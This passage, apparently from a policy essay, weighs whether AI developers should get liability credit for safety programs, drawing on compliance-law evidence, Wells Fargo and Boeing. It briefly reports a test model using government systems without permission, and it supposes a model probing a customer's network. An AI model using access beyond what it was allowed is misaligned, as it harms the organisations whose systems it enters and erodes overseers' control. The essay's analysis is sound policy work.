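| 80% | $27.0 million | −$2.2 million |

The paper program becomes the cheaper choice when about 73% of paper programs pass. Between 36% and 73%, the developer still picks the real program, but by a smaller margin, so a modest rise in its cost could change the decision. (The 36% compares the two programs with each other. Under full liability the developer's cheapest alternative to the real program is to have no program at all, and measuring against that raises the figure slightly, to 39%.)

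A credit that requires only a published document passes every program, so q/r is 1 and the test always fails the condition.

Ordinary negligence law fits the same framework, except that the jury decides who qualifies for the discount. A developer gets 100% off if the jury considers it careful and nothing off otherwise. Negligence therefore gives developers a stronger incentive than strict liability to choose real programs over paper ones only if juries accept paper programs less than 40% as often as real ones. Jury mistakes also matter more because the discount is larger. If juries accept 90% of real programs, a paper program becomes cheaper than a real one once they accept 58% of paper programs. The evidence-only position depends on accurate courts almost as much as a safe harbor does.

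### Better programs need a better test

The test has to be more accurate when real programs are more effective. If the real program cut the yearly chance of harm to 0.5%, its expected harm would be $5 million and the ratio would fall from 0.4 to 0.1. A test that passed 90% of real programs would then have to pass fewer than 9% of paper ones.

This happens because a developer receives the credit only after an accident, and careful developers have few accidents. With the original numbers, if half of all developers had real programs and half had paper ones, five of every seven developers in court would have paper programs. That share would be higher if the real programs were more effective.

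Developers also need the credit least when programs work well. Under full liability, the program that cuts the chance to 0.5% already costs the developer $26 million less than the paper one. A lenient test is good enough only for programs that achieve little. If the real program cut the chance only from 5% to 4%, the test could pass up to 72% of paper programs and still be good enough, but the developer would be spending $20 million to prevent $10 million of harm. A 60% credit awarded with perfect accuracy would make that wasteful program cheaper for the developer than having none, since its total cost would be $36 million instead of $50 million.

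A reward given every year, whether or not there is an accident, avoids the problem. A lower insurance premium is one example. If each developer that passed the test received $10 million a year, and 90% of real programs and 60% of paper programs passed, a developer would expect $9 million with a real program and $6 million with a paper one. The reward would strengthen the incentive to choose the real program by $3 million, whereas a 60% discount after accidents would weaken it by $7.2 million. The yearly reward works as long as real programs pass more often than paper ones, which is a much easier standard to meet.

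### Discounting from a higher penalty

The high penalty in Arlen and Kraakman's proposal also limits the damage when a developer gets credit by mistake. Suppose a developer that caused $1 billion of harm owed $2.5 billion, with $1 billion going to the victims and the rest to the state. A 60% discount for having an approved program would remove the state's share, but the developer would still owe the victims the full $1 billion.

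| How well the test works | Real program | Paper program |
|---|---|---|
| Passes every program | $40 million | $51 million |
| Passes 90% of real programs and 60% of paper ones | $43 million | $81 million |
| Makes no mistakes | $40 million | $126 million |

Even if the test cannot tell real programs from paper ones, the developer has the same incentive as under full liability, and any ability to tell them apart strengthens that incentive. At the error rate in the middle row, the real program is $38 million cheaper, whereas the same error rate nearly erased its advantage when the discount reduced compensation.

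The hospitals would receive full compensation in every case. But legislatures would first have to create the large penalty, because fines under the state AI laws are far too small. A developer whose good program failed the test would owe $2.5 billion for $1 billion of harm, which could make it too cautious.

### When the company can't pay

Raising a penalty doesn't make a company more careful if it already couldn't pay the lower one. Suppose the developer in the example has only $300 million. Whatever a court orders, its expected payments are 5% of $300 million without a real program, or $15 million, and 2% with one, or $6 million. Adding the $20 million cost of the real program brings the total to $26 million, compared with $15 million for having no program. The developer would choose to have no program, even though the real one would prevent $30 million of expected harm a year.

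Credit doesn't solve this, because a 60% discount on a $1 billion judgment still leaves $400 million, which is more than the developer has, so the discount saves it nothing. Even if real programs earned full immunity and it was always awarded correctly, the developer would pay $20 million for the program, against $15 million for doing nothing.

Economists call such defendants "judgment proof", and *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes how they behave. Under strict liability, they take too little care because they bear only part of the loss. Negligence can work better because a careful company escapes liability altogether, so it gains more from being careful. In the example, the developer would need about $667 million in assets before strict liability made the real program worthwhile. Under negligence with accurate courts, $400 million would be enough. This favors treating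 programs as evidence over imposing full liability, at least for companies with assets between those two amounts.

The largest developers could easily pay $1 billion, so their limited assets matter mainly when the harm is enormous and the precaution is expensive. If delaying a model for a year would cost a developer $30 billion and lower the chance of a $20 trillion catastrophe by one percentage point, the delay would prevent $200 billion of expected harm. But a developer worth $1 trillion would save only $10 billion in expected damages, so liability alone would not give it enough financial reason to wait.

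Shavell (2005) examined requirements that companies hold a minimum amount of assets or buy liability insurance. Insurance would give the developer with $300 million a reason to run a real program if the premium reflected the risk. A fair premium for $1 billion of cover would be $50 million without a real program and $20 million with one. The program itself costs $20 million, so running it would again be cheaper, at $40 million in total. If the insurer couldn't tell whether a program was real, it would charge the same premium either way, and the developer would save $20 million by skipping the real one.

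### What the arithmetic leaves out

The numbers are invented, and nobody can measure the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe well enough to tell whether the true ratio is 0.4 or 0.04. Several omissions may also make the case for credit look weaker than it is.

Legal costs are only part of what a developer loses after an accident. If a disaster also cost it $500 million in lost business, the real program would be cheaper, at $38 million against $46 million, even with the 60% discount for any documented program. A developer that depends on its customers' trust therefore has a reason to be careful regardless of how much legal credit it gets.

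A demanding test can also make oversight expensive to fake. If a developer had to produce years of detailed logs and give outsiders access to its staff, a convincing paper program might cost $15 million instead of $1 million. The paper program would then cost $35 million in total, compared with $28 million for a real one, so the developer would save money by running a real program even if the fake always fooled the people checking it.

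The example also omits facts that weaken the case for credit. In it, the developer is a single careful decision-maker, but in practice the manager who skips a test to meet a launch date may have left long before any lawsuit. A discount that depends on a future judgment may hardly affect that manager, who would care more about next year's bonus. Real programs also vary widely, and a fixed pass mark gives a developer little reason to exceed it.

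### Credit for reporting an incident

Federal law rewards self-reporting, which means telling the authorities about a violation or incident before they find it, more than it rewards a good program. Under the sentencing guidelines, a company that reports its crime and cooperates can get five points off its score, compared with three for an effective program.

The Justice Department's Criminal Division went further in May 2025, promising not to prosecute a company that voluntarily reports its misconduct, cooperates fully and promptly fixes the problem, except in aggravating circumstances such as especially serious or widespread wrongdoing. A company that reports in good faith but narrowly misses these terms can still get as much as 75% off the low end of the fine range. In March 2026, the department adopted a similar policy for nearly all its corporate criminal cases except antitrust, which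 has had its own leniency program for decades.

A company that escapes prosecution this way must still give up its profits from the crime and compensate its victims. If the developer in the hospital example discovered that a manager had lied to customers about safety tests, reporting the fraud could save it from a criminal conviction, but the hospitals could still sue for their $2 billion.

The reward for reporting can be small if the penalty for silence is large enough. Suppose a model does $10 million of damage, and outsiders would trace it to the developer only one time in five. If a silent developer must pay $50 million when the damage is traced to it, the expected cost of silence is $10 million. Reporting makes detection certain, so under Arlen and Kraakman's formula a developer that reports should pay $10 million, the harm divided by a detection probability of 1. Raising the payment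 for silence to $60 million raises the expected cost of silence to $12 million, which gives the developer a reason to report while it still bears the full cost of the harm. Excusing it from all payment would also lead it to report, but would remove much of its reason to prevent the damage.

State AI laws don't yet provide that kind of pressure. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, so a developer with a one-in-five chance of being caught not reporting an incident would expect to pay at most $200,000. But *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) points out that a candid report can help a plaintiff or prosecutor establish what a company knew and when. A report that raised the developer's chance of losing a $2 billion lawsuit by one percentage point would cost it $20 million on average.

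### From threats to incentives at the White House

The Trump administration tried threats first. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a test model had used government systems without permission. The White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded that reporting such incidents was a national security obligation. It named no penalty for companies that stayed silent, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). The task force's leaders warned that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated". But *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that they discussed no new laws or rules at their first formal meeting.

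The task force discussed incentives at a meeting on November 12, but accounts differ on who would benefit. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an article from a software vendor, describes advice that agencies limit regulatory liability for 12 months for AI companies that report critical incidents. The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters account, describes a narrower idea, that providers of critical infrastructure, such as banks, energy companies and emergency services, should be able to come forward "without fear of legal consequences." In that account, AI developers came up separately, in a discussion of national standards for reporting safety incidents.

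The Reuters account is more reliable and fits later events better. Geller (2026) reports in *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing* that a White House memo of December 7 told agencies to review their policies on cybersecurity incidents and encourage voluntary sharing. Stan (2026) reports in *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat sharing* that agencies have 12 months to do this and should propose ways to reduce the liability that reporting can bring. Companies would remain responsible for fixing the weaknesses they report. The memo concerns companies facing cyber threats in general, so calling it a liability shield for AI developers is misleading.

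In the hospital example, the hospitals might benefit more than the developer. A hospital that admitted it had left a known security flaw unfixed might avoid a regulator's penalty. The developer might avoid one too if it volunteered what it knew about the attack. But agencies can only promise to limit their own enforcement, so the hospitals could still sue the developer for negligence under state law.

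Congress can go further than agencies. For example, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some private lawsuits over sharing threat information, but it doesn't excuse carelessness that let an attack happen. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a temporary extension keeps those protections in place until December 11, 2026.

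### Why a report is easier to reward than a program

An agency can see whether and when a company reported an incident without judging whether the company's tests were adequate, and a company that stayed silent can't easily claim later that it reported. Rewarding reports also directly addresses the problem Arlen identified, because the reward offsets a cost that reporting creates. A company with a good safety program, by contrast, already benefits from it by having fewer accidents to pay for.

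The government also often depends on the company for information about misconduct. Arlen and Kornhauser (2022), in *Deterring Corporate Crime*, argue that the law needs reliable detection to deter misconduct, whether through sanctions or social norms. It is hard to imagine reliably detecting a model's misbehavior inside a developer's systems without the developer's help.

Leniency is easiest to justify for near-misses, because nobody has lost anything and so it takes no compensation from anyone. Federal guidance published in October, which Hoefer describes, invites developers to report events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of losing control of a model, even if nothing came of it. Suppose that two months before the attack, the developer's staff had noticed the model probing a customer's network and stopped it. A prompt warning might have led the developer to restrict the model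 and the hospitals to tighten their security. In exchange for that warning, a regulator could reasonably waive any penalty for the earlier event.

Companies can still abuse a reward for reporting. They could send regulators hundreds of trivial incidents, describe serious ones vaguely, or report only after a journalist starts asking questions. The Justice Department deals with some of this by requiring companies to cooperate and fix problems as well as disclose them, and by refusing full credit when a company reports only because exposure is imminent. An AI reporting rule would need similar conditions, including a requirement that developers provide the logs an outsider would need to check their account. It would also have to reward prompt reporting, because a warning after the attack would come too late to protect the hospitals' data.

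## Whether compliance programs reduce wrongdoing

The earlier arithmetic assumed that a real program would cut the yearly chance of harm from 5% to 2%. Nobody has measured such an effect at an AI developer. Researchers have studied programs against fraud, pollution, workplace injuries and harassment for decades, but still can't say with much confidence how much the programs achieve.

The effect of compliance programs is hard to measure, partly because companies choose their own. A conscientious company may set up a good program but would have had few violations without it, so the program looks more effective than it is. Programs can also look less effective than they are, because a company may set one up to placate regulators who have just caught it breaking the rules.

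Better detection also distorts the figures. In the earlier fraud example, monitoring halved the number of frauds, but a researcher with only the government's records would conclude that it had tripled them.

Researchers can try to measure wrongdoing by asking people what happened to them. *The promise and peril of sexual harassment programs* (Dobbin and Kalev, 2019) recounts how this worked in US federal agencies. In 1980, when the agencies offered almost no training on sexual harassment, 42% of the women who worked for them reported at least one of six specific kinds of harassment in the previous two years. By 1987, three-quarters of federal workers had completed training, but the figure was still 42%, and in 1994 it was 44%. That suggests the training achieved little, but harassment might have risen without it, or women might have become more willing to report it.

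Surveys by the compliance profession are more encouraging. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *State of Ethics in Large Companies* reports that pressure to break the rules and retaliation against people who report misconduct become "extremely rare" in the largest companies with effective programs. The finding is partly circular, since a program is more likely to look effective at a company where little goes wrong. The organization also has an interest in showing that programs work.

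### Having the standard parts isn't enough

By 2003, US law in many fields already reduced liability for companies with compliance programs. That year, the law professor Kimberly Krawiec reviewed the evidence in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*. She identified only three large studies that tested whether the measures in the federal sentencing guidelines deter lawbreaking, and none found that they do.

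The oldest study covered 485 corporations and the cases four federal agencies brought against them from 1973 through 1980. It found little relationship between codes of conduct and violations. The second, *Motive, Opportunity, Choice, and Corporate Illegality* (1997), used data on 80 industrial companies and found that serious environmental violations were more frequent in less profitable industries.

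The third and most relevant study, *Ethical Compliance Programs and Corporate Illegality* (McKendall, DeMarr and Jones-Rikkers, 2002), compared companies' programs with their violations of federal workplace-safety law. It measured every feature the guidelines then recommended, except whether a particular person was in charge. The programs had no effect on violations overall, and companies with more of the recommended features had more "willful" and "repeat" violations. A violation is willful if the employer committed it knowingly or with plain indifference to the law.

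McKendall and colleagues speculated that some companies use their programs to hide managers' involvement or to reduce liability for deliberate lawbreaking. That speculation goes well beyond their data. A company that inspectors catch breaking the same rule twice has good reason to expand its program, so the violations may have led to the larger program rather than resulted from it.

Studies of ethics codes have a different weakness. In one that Krawiec describes, a researcher interviewed 57 employees at four large Canadian companies. Most said that their company's code had not changed their behavior and could not give specific examples of it doing so. But employees who had never considered misconduct, such as taking a bribe, would have no example to give, whether or not the code had influenced them.

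Krawiec concluded that many compliance programs may be largely window dressing that makes a company look respectable and lowers its liability, though she accepted that most managers probably want to prevent violations. Her evidence best supports the narrower conclusion that a program's features alone predict little about wrongdoing. The large studies mostly recorded which program features a company had, not how well they worked, so they can't show that well-run programs fail.

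More recent legal scholarship hasn't settled the matter. *In Search of Effective Ethics and Compliance Programs* (2014) argues that ineffective programs have persisted despite the discount in the guidelines. *Purpose-Driven Compliance* (2026) says large companies' programs have become increasingly sophisticated but argues that the motives behind them may be flawed. It recommends designing each program around the company's own purpose, risks and ethical standards, because enforcement authorities necessarily accept imperfect compliance.

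### The chemical industry's promises

The closest precedent for AI safety frameworks may be Responsible Care, a program that the main US chemical trade association launched in 1989. Public trust in the industry had collapsed, especially after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Members had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices.

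The codes listed practices for companies to follow but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying an amount. A company could have complied by using less paper in its offices, as King and Lenox (2000) point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. Each company graded its own progress, and the association had never expelled one for falling short.

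King and Lenox tracked 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They used a federal inventory of toxic emissions, gave more weight to more dangerous chemicals, and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business. The companies that joined the program were already dirtier than their peers. After joining, they improved no faster than nonmembers, and in some analyses they improved more slowly.

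The evidence that members did worse than non-members is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Members may also have reported their early emissions more honestly, which would make them look dirtier at the start. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could have truthfully advertised a large improvement that it would probably have made without joining.

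In 2013, the economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found that plants in the program polluted more than comparable plants outside it but had fewer accidents. This may be because an explosion destroys the company's plant and injures its staff, while most of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbors. If so, the program worked better where the company already bore much of the loss, which would support making AI developers pay for the harm their models cause.

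The US nuclear industry also polices itself, apparently with more success. Its association, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, is backed by a federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The institute twice passed its findings on a plant to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox suggest that informed outsiders with the power to punish may be what Responsible Care lacked. They also note that nuclear operators were fewer than chemical companies and competed less. Frontier AI developers are also few, but they compete fiercely.

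The chemical industry later moved in that direction. An industry representative quoted in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) responded to the research by citing a new management system and a mandatory security program with third-party verification.

### When companies follow through

Some companies keep their promises to police themselves. The Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied US industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to see whether those that had committed to such self-policing went on to comply better.

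Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and also if they had volunteered without an explicit threat of punishment. Those with poor records were significantly less likely to do so. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace enforcement.

The result about threats may partly reflect existing differences between companies, because regulators choose whom to threaten, and a company that makes promises only after a threat may have been less committed from the start. The result about past records is a bigger problem for liability credit, because the companies whose behavior most needs to change seem least likely to do what they promise. A legislature could require a developer that has previously broken its framework to show several years of compliance before it earns any credit.

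A more recent field experiment addresses self-selection. Bangladeshi law requires factories to have safety committees of workers and managers, but many committees did little. Laura Boudreau's *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (2024) describes a trial in 84 garment factories that supplied a group of 29 foreign clothing companies. The group enforced the committee rule at a random selection of the factories. Those factories complied better with the law, and their physical safety improved slightly. The better-managed factories accounted for most of the improvement.

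The trial is especially useful because the committees were part of the factories' own safety programs. Outside pressure made the committees work better, but the effect on safety was small and depended on the factory already having capable managers.

### A benchmark from safety inspections

Workplace inspections suggest how much outside enforcement can achieve without any promise from the company. California's safety agency chose some workplaces for inspection at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these with 409 similar, eligible workplaces that the agency had not chosen.

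Levine (2012) told Congress that inspected companies had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no loss of sales or jobs and no sign that inspections threatened the companies' survival. The agency chose workplaces at random, so the result could not have come from safer companies volunteering for inspection.

The same team later studied a larger federal program, which sent inspectors to workplaces with injury rates two to four times the national average, according to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. The team estimated that each randomly assigned inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, again a fall of about 9%.

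These gains are worthwhile but much smaller than the 60% reduction in the earlier arithmetic. With a 9% reduction, the same $20 million program would prevent only $4.5 million of expected harm a year, so rewarding it would waste money even if it were genuine. An AI safety program could well achieve more than a single factory inspection, but supporters of credit would need evidence that it does, and nobody has run a trial comparing inspections with companies' own programs.

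### The harassment procedures that backfired

Companies' sincere efforts can also make things worse. When the Supreme Court created the harassment defense in 1998, 95% of companies already had a formal complaint procedure and 74% had training. Dobbin and Kalev tested both with data on 805 private employers from 1971 to 2002.

The researchers judged anti-harassment measures by changes in the share of managers who are women, rather than by counting harassment. Women who are harassed often leave their jobs, so the researchers reasoned that an effective measure should raise this share and a harmful one should lower it. They compared each workplace before and after it adopted a measure, controlling for other personnel policies and for trends in its state and industry.

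| Measure | Employers with it by 2002 | What happened to women's share of management jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Formal complaint procedure | 98% | Fell for black, Hispanic and Asian-American women in workplaces with few women managers |
| Training for managers | 82% | Rose by about 14% to 16% for some groups, depending on the workplace |
| Training for all employees | 64% | Fell for white women, with no gain for other groups |

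The increases are relative, so a 16% rise would take a 5% share to about 5.8%. White women gained most from manager training where few managers were women. The other three groups gained where women already held more than 37.5% of management jobs.

Complaint procedures can do harm because using one is risky. In one survey of federal workers, 66% of those who had complained reported retaliation. The effect of training seems to depend on how it treats people. Manager training taught managers to recognize trouble and step in, whereas training for ordinary employees mostly listed forbidden acts, which treated them as suspects. In laboratory studies, some men became more hostile after that kind of employee training. Manager training did not improve the complaint procedures.

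The evidence is good but indirect. An employer may set up a complaint procedure because harassment is getting worse, and women's share of management can change for many other reasons. Dobbin and Kalev checked one alternative explanation, that manager training only signals a wish to promote women. Diversity training for managers should send the same signal, but it did not have the same effect.

These results are a reason for caution about having legislators list the features that reduce a developer's liability. The defense the Court created in 1998 gave every employer a reason to have a complaint procedure, the measure that seemed to do the most harm in workplaces where most managers were men. A legislature that listed approved AI safety measures today would have much less evidence than the Court had, and developers would keep using those measures long after better ones appeared.

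### How Wells Fargo's program failed

Wells Fargo, one of the largest US banks, had most of the usual parts of a compliance program while its employees opened millions of accounts that customers may never have authorized. Its ethics rules prohibited opening accounts without customers' consent, and trainers explicitly told branch staff not to do it. The bank also had an ethics hotline, investigated complaints, and dismissed about 5,300 people for improper sales practices over roughly five years.

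But the bank's sales targets encouraged the same employees to cheat. The bank wanted each household to have eight of its products. Managers tracked sales daily, and staff who fell short could lose their jobs. The bank's independent directors reported in 2017 that leaders of the retail division called the targets "50/50 plans", because they expected only half the regions to meet them. An employee in the other half could expect trouble for missing the target, but could avoid it by cheating if nobody noticed.

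In 2004, an internal investigator at Wells Fargo reported that cases of employees cheating on sales had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 that year. The investigator wrote that employees cheated because they feared losing their jobs, and recommended reducing or abolishing the sales goals. The bank abolished them only after regulators and the city of Los Angeles made it pay $185 million in 2016.

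Meanwhile, managers mostly treated each case as the fault of a dishonest employee. The retail division's risk officer reported to the head of the division, who was responsible for the targets. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, later alleged that the division's monitoring flagged only the most extreme 0.01% to 0.05% of employees for investigation. In May 2015, a board committee learned of 230 dismissals. The directors learned the true figure, about 5,300, when the bank settled with regulators 16 months later.

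In 2020 Wells Fargo agreed to pay $3 billion to settle federal criminal and civil investigations. It admitted that it had pressured employees with unrealistic sales goals between 2002 and 2016.

The 5,300 dismissals illustrate the measurement problem. Before the scandal, an executive could have cited them as proof that the bank enforced its rules, but they were also a sign that the targets were causing misconduct faster than investigators could remove the people responsible.

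One notorious failure can't show how often such programs fail, and the independent directors had an interest in blaming managers rather than the board. Even so, the 2004 memo shows that part of the program worked. The investigator found the problem, explained its cause and proposed the right remedy. But no one at the bank with the power to change the targets had a reason to do so.

An AI developer could easily repeat this. Suppose the developer in the hospital example requires full cyberattack testing but pays its product managers a bonus for releasing the model by June, and the engineer's memo arrives in May. If one of those managers decides whether to delay the release, the framework depends on that manager's willingness to give up the bonus.

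### Which features predict a working program

The studies and the Wells Fargo case point to several features that distinguish effective compliance programs from those that exist only on paper. The evidence is much stronger for some of these features than for others.

| Feature | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders inspect the company and can impose consequences | Random safety inspections, the Bangladesh trial, clean-air facilities | Strong that inspection reduces harm; moderate that it makes internal programs work |
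| The people who check don't depend on those they check | The Gujarat auditor trial, Wells Fargo | Strong for outside auditors; a single case for internal staff |
| Managers know how to step in, and do | Harassment training | Moderate, from an indirect measure |
| People can report problems without retaliation, and someone acts on what they report | Harassment surveys, Wells Fargo | Moderate |
| The company had a good record before it made its promises | Clean-air facilities | Moderate, from one observational study |
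| Pay and deadlines don't reward breaking the rules | Wells Fargo, violations in less profitable industries | Suggestive |
| The company must achieve a result as well as follow a process | Responsible Care | Weak, because nobody tested the alternative |

The evidence on pay is weak partly because few companies would let researchers assign bonus schemes at random to see which produced more fraud, so pay could still matter a lot. The Wells Fargo investigator's explanation is what most people would expect, and a legislature could reasonably act on it without waiting for such an experiment.

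The table leaves out support from senior managers because it is hard to measure separately, though it probably matters. In one study of the US armed forces that Dobbin and Kalev cite, women who thought their leaders had made an honest effort to stop harassment reported less of it and considered training and complaint handling more effective. People interviewed for *Sexual harassment at work* likewise valued clear warnings from leaders before anything had happened. But both sources rely on what the women remembered, and women who were treated well are likely to think better of their leaders.

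Written policies, training courses and hotlines are omitted because nearly every large company has them, so having them doesn't distinguish a good program from a bad one. A company may still need them, just as the Bangladeshi factories needed safety committees before anyone could make those committees effective.

The best-supported feature is inspection by someone with power over the company, which a developer can't create by writing a better framework. That favors giving credit only to programs that outsiders have checked, provided that the outsiders are independent and somebody acts on their findings. In the Bangladesh trial, the clothing companies that enforced the rule were also the factories' customers, which gave the factories a strong reason to cooperate. An independent verifier that an AI developer hires and can replace doesn't have that power.

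Several of the other features leave records that would help decide the hospitals' claim. Bonus plans would show whether managers gained by skipping tests, and an organization chart would show whether the head of safety reported to the person in charge of the launch. Emails would show what happened after the engineer sent the memo. A published safety framework seldom contains any of this, and the hospitals would normally have to sue to get it.

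## Whether courts and regulators can tell a working program from a paper one

Bonus plans, organization charts and emails would help the hospitals only if whoever decided the case could judge what they showed about the developer. Federal judges have assessed compliance programs since 1991 but have almost never granted the sentencing reduction for an effective one. Of the 4,946 organizations that federal courts sentenced from fiscal 1992 through fiscal 2021, only 11 received the reduction, and 89.6% had no program, according to Grilli and colleagues.

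Judges applied the fine formula to only 2,421 of the 4,946 organizations, and the rest could not have received the discount. Of those 2,421, about 1 in 220 received it. The data also show that 398 organizations had some kind of program before sentencing, but some may have set theirs up after the crime, which is too late to earn the discount.

The latest figures are similar. Of the 36 organizations to which judges applied the formula in fiscal 2025, one had an effective program and 35 had none, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Culpability Factors for Sentenced Organizations*. The Commission's table has no category for programs judged ineffective, so a company with a paper program presumably counts as having none. In fiscal 2021, 58% of sentenced organizations reported having some sort of program, so at least some of the 35 probably had one too.

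### Why so few companies get the discount

These numbers would be almost as low if judges never made a mistake, so they don't show that judges are extremely strict. Suppose 1,000 companies each have an employee who commits a crime, and half the companies have good programs. Prosecutors charge 400 of the 500 with bad programs and 25 of the 500 with good ones. A judge who made no mistakes would then give the discount to 25 of the 425 companies charged, or about 6%.

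The numbers in the example are invented, but prosecutors do filter cases this way. Since 1999, the Justice Department has told them to consider a company's compliance program when deciding whether to charge it. Manatt's *DOJ’s First‑Ever Corporate Enforcement Policy* describes the department's March 2026 leniency policy, which also keeps many self-reporting companies out of court. A company usually needs a working program to find misconduct it can report. Among the companies that do reach sentencing, about 70% had fewer than 50 employees, and only 8% had 500 or more.

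Judges also cannot give credit in many of the cases they do see, because a company generally loses it if senior people took part in the crime. *How the Proposed Amendments to the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines Will Affect Corporate Compliance* (Huneke, 2010) reports that commenters on the guidelines blamed this rule for the lack of discounts. More than half of the organizations sentenced under the formula had their scores raised because people with authority had joined in or tolerated the crime.

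The Commission added an exception in 2010, but only for companies that promptly reported the crime. Critics doubted it would help many companies, and they seem to have been right. None of the 11 organizations that had received the discount by 2021 had reported its own offense, so apparently none had qualified through the exception. No organization in the fiscal 2025 table received credit for self-reporting either.

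Grilli and colleagues examined the 11 successful organizations to see what an effective program looks like. Six had fewer than 50 employees. Seven received the discount even though their scores also went up because people with authority were involved, so judges don't seem to have been uniformly strict. But the court files didn't describe the programs in enough detail to explain why judges had approved of them. Almost 93% of sentenced organizations plead guilty, usually on terms the two sides have already negotiated, so a judge may never hear competing evidence about whether the program worked. After three decades, the sentencing record provides very little evidence of how well judges can recognize a good program.

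### The questions prosecutors ask

Prosecutors therefore make most of these decisions. Their guide is the U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024), which is in its fifth version, according to *Key Insights from DOJ's September 2024 Update to "Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs"* (Jestin, Bitkower and colleagues, 2024). Prosecutors are supposed to find out whether a company has a "paper program", and the guide lists three main questions for them to ask. In the hospital example, each question would lead them to different evidence at the AI developer.

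| Question | Some of what prosecutors examine | What they might find at the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the program well designed? | Whether the company identified its own main risks, keeps that assessment current and puts most effort into the worst of them | Nobody had considered tasks that last longer than an hour |
| Does it have the resources and power to function? | The rank, budget and independence of compliance staff, and whether pay rewards misconduct | Product managers earn a bonus for releasing the model by June |
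| Does it work in practice? | How the misconduct came to light, what warnings the company missed, and whether it found and fixed the cause | Nobody answered the engineer's memo |

The best of the detailed questions are about events rather than documents. Prosecutors may ask whether compliance staff have ever stopped or changed a deal, and whether managers have refused compliance staff's requests for money. They may ask whether the company has tested its hotline by following a report from start to finish. Another question is whether employees can meet their commercial targets without breaking the rules, which would have directly addressed the problem at Wells Fargo.

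Prosecutors may also ask which messaging apps employees use for work and whether the messages delete themselves. These questions are relevant to the fear that liability will discourage developers from keeping written records of safety warnings. If a developer's lawyers told engineers to raise concerns only in disappearing messages, a prosecutor could count that instruction against the whole program.

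The 2024 version added questions about artificial intelligence. Prosecutors may ask how a company assesses the risk that AI will cause it to break the law, what controls keep the technology to its intended purpose, and what standard of human decision-making the company compares it with. They may also ask how quickly the company can detect and correct an AI system's bad decisions. These questions are mainly about companies that use AI in their own business or compliance work. They would apply to a developer that let its model approve payments, but they help little in deciding whether the developer had tested the model well enough before selling it.

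The department admits that one of the hardest questions is whether a program was working at the time of the crime, especially if the company didn't catch the crime quickly. It describes its questions as "neither a checklist nor a formula", which makes them harder to satisfy with paperwork but also means a company can't predict the answer. Two prosecutors could reasonably disagree about the same company, and they rarely have to publish their reasons for not charging it.

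### Boeing's three years of promises

Boeing is a useful test of prosecutors' judgment because they assessed its program in both 2021 and 2024. Two 737 MAX airliners crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. Two of Boeing's technical pilots had misled the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about the software, and pilots' training materials did not mention it.

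In January 2021, the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States but agreed to drop the charge after three years if the company met the terms of an agreement. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion: a $243.6 million penalty, $1.77 billion for its airline customers and $500 million for the families of the dead. It also promised to strengthen its program against fraud.

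The department chose not to require an independent monitor to check that promise, partly because it believed the deception had not spread through the company and that senior managers had not helped with it. It also gave weight to improvements Boeing had already made. The board had created a permanent committee on aerospace safety, and the company had set up a new safety organization and had its engineers report to the chief engineer instead of business unit heads. Boeing would test its own program and send the department yearly reports.

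Those reforms were sensible, since Wells Fargo's experience suggests that it matters a great deal who supervises the people doing the checking. But a prosecutor could confirm all of the reforms from an organization chart, and none of them proved that an engineer who raised a problem would get an answer.

On January 5, 2024, two days before the agreement was due to end, a panel blew out of the side of a 737 MAX in flight. Four bolts that should have held it in place were missing when the plane left Boeing's factory. In May, the department told a federal court in Texas that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to "design, implement, and enforce" an adequate program against fraud throughout its operations. Boeing said it had honored the agreement, and no court ever ruled on whether it had.

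By then, a panel of experts had examined the company much more closely. The FAA had convened it because Congress ordered a review after the crashes, and it read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and conducted more than 250 interviews. In February 2024 the panel reported that senior managers and other staff had very different impressions of the safety culture, and it doubted that employees could report problems without fear of retaliation. It had begun its work long before the accident, so hindsight explains less of its criticism than it might of the prosecutors'.

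The case ended without a conviction:

- In July 2024, Boeing agreed to plead guilty, pay another $243.6 million and accept an independent monitor.
- In December 2024, Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal, objecting to its terms on diversity in choosing the monitor and to the court's small role in the choice.
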